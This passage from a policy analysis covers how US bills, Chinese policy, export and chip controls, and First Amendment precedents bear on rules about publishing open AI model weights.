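Congress has not passed any of the bills that would go further. One of the clearest on open release is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about LLaMA. Its definition of "deploy" explicitly includes releasing an open-source system. Under the bill, a developer could not put an advanced system on the market until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

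By December 2026 there were three newer proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them.

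Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least strict of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, since revised, would have applied to developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, about 25 times the estimate for R1. It would have required developers to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks by the time they deployed it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

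Even if their wording were the same for both, these bills would have different effects on a developer that publishes weights and one that runs a service. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If a model's weights were already public, the emergency power could stop American companies from running it but would do little about private copies.

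The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. A company that publishes weights might therefore have to pay for harm caused by a copy that somebody else had modified, unless the law shifted liability to that person. Even a small chance of a large claim could persuade a university or start-up not to publish weights.

A separate bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). If this duty covered downloaded copies, no developer could meet it, so the bill would in effect ban publishing the weights of such systems. The bill would hardly affect open release if the duty covered only the developer's own computers.

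### China's policy on open weights

The Chinese government has encouraged open models. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 called for international open-source communities, and its "AI Plus" policy the next month promoted open-source development at home. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and those services may need a security assessment and registration. Publishing weights without offering such a service does not by itself fall under those rules.

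A safety framework issued under China's internet regulator in September 2025 warned that flaws in an open model can spread to the products built on it. But the government did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, and Z.ai presented its two-week delay as its own decision.

Openness also serves China's interests. Foreign companies are more willing to build on a Chinese model if they can run it on their own computers, and each one that does becomes less dependent on American suppliers. When reports of a possible American ban appeared in July, the state-run newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese experts who thought a ban would backfire and not stop China's progress (Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). Their comments suggest why the Chinese government would be reluctant to restrict releases that the American government finds inconvenient, though they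 are not official policy.

The table compares what the rules and proposals cover.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Published algorithms | Published weights | Running model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Not covered | Covered, with fewer duties unless the model poses systemic risk | Covered |
| White House review | Voluntary | Not covered | American open models exempt | Most capable closed models |
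| White House accord | Voluntary | Not covered | Company controls and audits | Company controls and audits |
| 2025 Senate bill | Proposed | Not covered | Approval before release | Approval before release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Not covered | Approval, if publishing weights counts as release | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Limits on capability growth could slow research | Government could block release | Government could block release or internal use |
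| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Not covered | Government could block dangerous models | Government could block dangerous models |
| China's 2023 rules | In force | Not covered | Not covered by publication alone | Public services in mainland China |

### When a laboratory abroad publishes anyway

Suppose Congress requires laboratories to get a regulator's approval before publishing model weights. On 1 March, an American laboratory asks to publish the weights of a model that can build browser exploits, and the regulator refuses. On 1 July, a laboratory abroad publishes an equally capable model. The refusal has kept the capability from most attackers for four months, giving defenders time to fix flaws. From July the refusal protects nobody, but the American laboratory still can't publish, so universities and small companies adopt the foreign model.

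If the foreign laboratory had published in February instead, the refusal would have caused no delay. This is closer to the situation in 2026, because most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Hedlin argues that an American ban would leave the world relying on Chinese models, with less American influence over their safety. He would prefer that the government pay American laboratories for open models that meet safety and performance criteria.

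In July, 32 companies and industry groups made a related argument against early restrictions. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but said that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Many of the signers also had a commercial interest in open models, which increase demand for the chips, computing or services they sell.

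The regulator could answer part of this objection by blocking only models that are clearly more capable than the best open models already available. The Commerce Department took a similar approach in January 2025, when it restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Blocking only the more capable models avoids pointless refusals, but it lets the least cautious laboratory in the world set the standard, and many small increases in danger can add up.

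Governments can also act after a model is published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at that stage, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting is a plausible one, because many people will rent machines to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. A government could require hosting companies to identify their customers and look for attacks. None of the services Epoch AI used for its Firefox experiment blocked the work, so hosting companies could do more. But a gang could escape these checks by using its own server or a host in a country without such rules.

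Officials have also considered measures that would discourage American businesses from using Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have largely cut off American access to their technology without a licence, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so by October 2026. In November officials were discussing a milder plan, which would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Such a rule might reduce dependence on China, but it would not stop criminals from using these models, since they are unlikely to comply.

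Chip controls work earlier, by making it harder for the foreign laboratory to train the model at all. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* describes a planned rule against renting advanced chips in other countries, a common way around the controls. Chip controls can delay a capable model without restricting American publication. But better algorithms and distillation reduce the number of chips a laboratory needs, so the delay is likely to shrink.

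Only an agreement between states would apply the same limit to both laboratories in the example. Hedlin thinks the United States would be more likely to negotiate one if it had advanced open models, since both sides would then give something up. He also suggests sharing methods for making open models safer, as Washington once shared nuclear safety technology with Moscow. An agreement on publication would be easier to monitor than one on training, which can be done in secret, because everyone can see when a laboratory posts its weights. But by then the harm would be hard to undo, and an agreement between two countries would not bind a laboratory in a third.

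### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

In the United States, an approval rule would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest precedents come from cryptography. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program's source code. Joseph Meyer had invoked the same export rules in his 1977 letter.

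In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that Bernstein's source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

Code that is protected as speech can still be restricted in some cases. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Courts usually ask whether this kind of restriction serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and whether it limits much more speech than it needs to.

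None of these cases involved weights. A court might give weights less protection than source code, or none, because people write code partly for other people to read, and nobody writes or reads a model's billions of weights in that way. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. A narrow rule for models that fail a specific test, with a fast decision and a right to appeal, would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a licence requirement for all large models.

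A paper describing an algorithm has a stronger claim to protection as speech than model weights do, but that claim has limits. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

It is unclear whether Americans have a right to receive foreign model weights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in 2025 it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, because it accepted the government's concern about the data TikTok collected. A model that runs on the user's own computer need not send any data to China, so that concern would be a weaker justification for banning Chinese weights. Rules on chips and hosting companies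 would largely avoid the speech question because they regulate equipment and services rather than publication.
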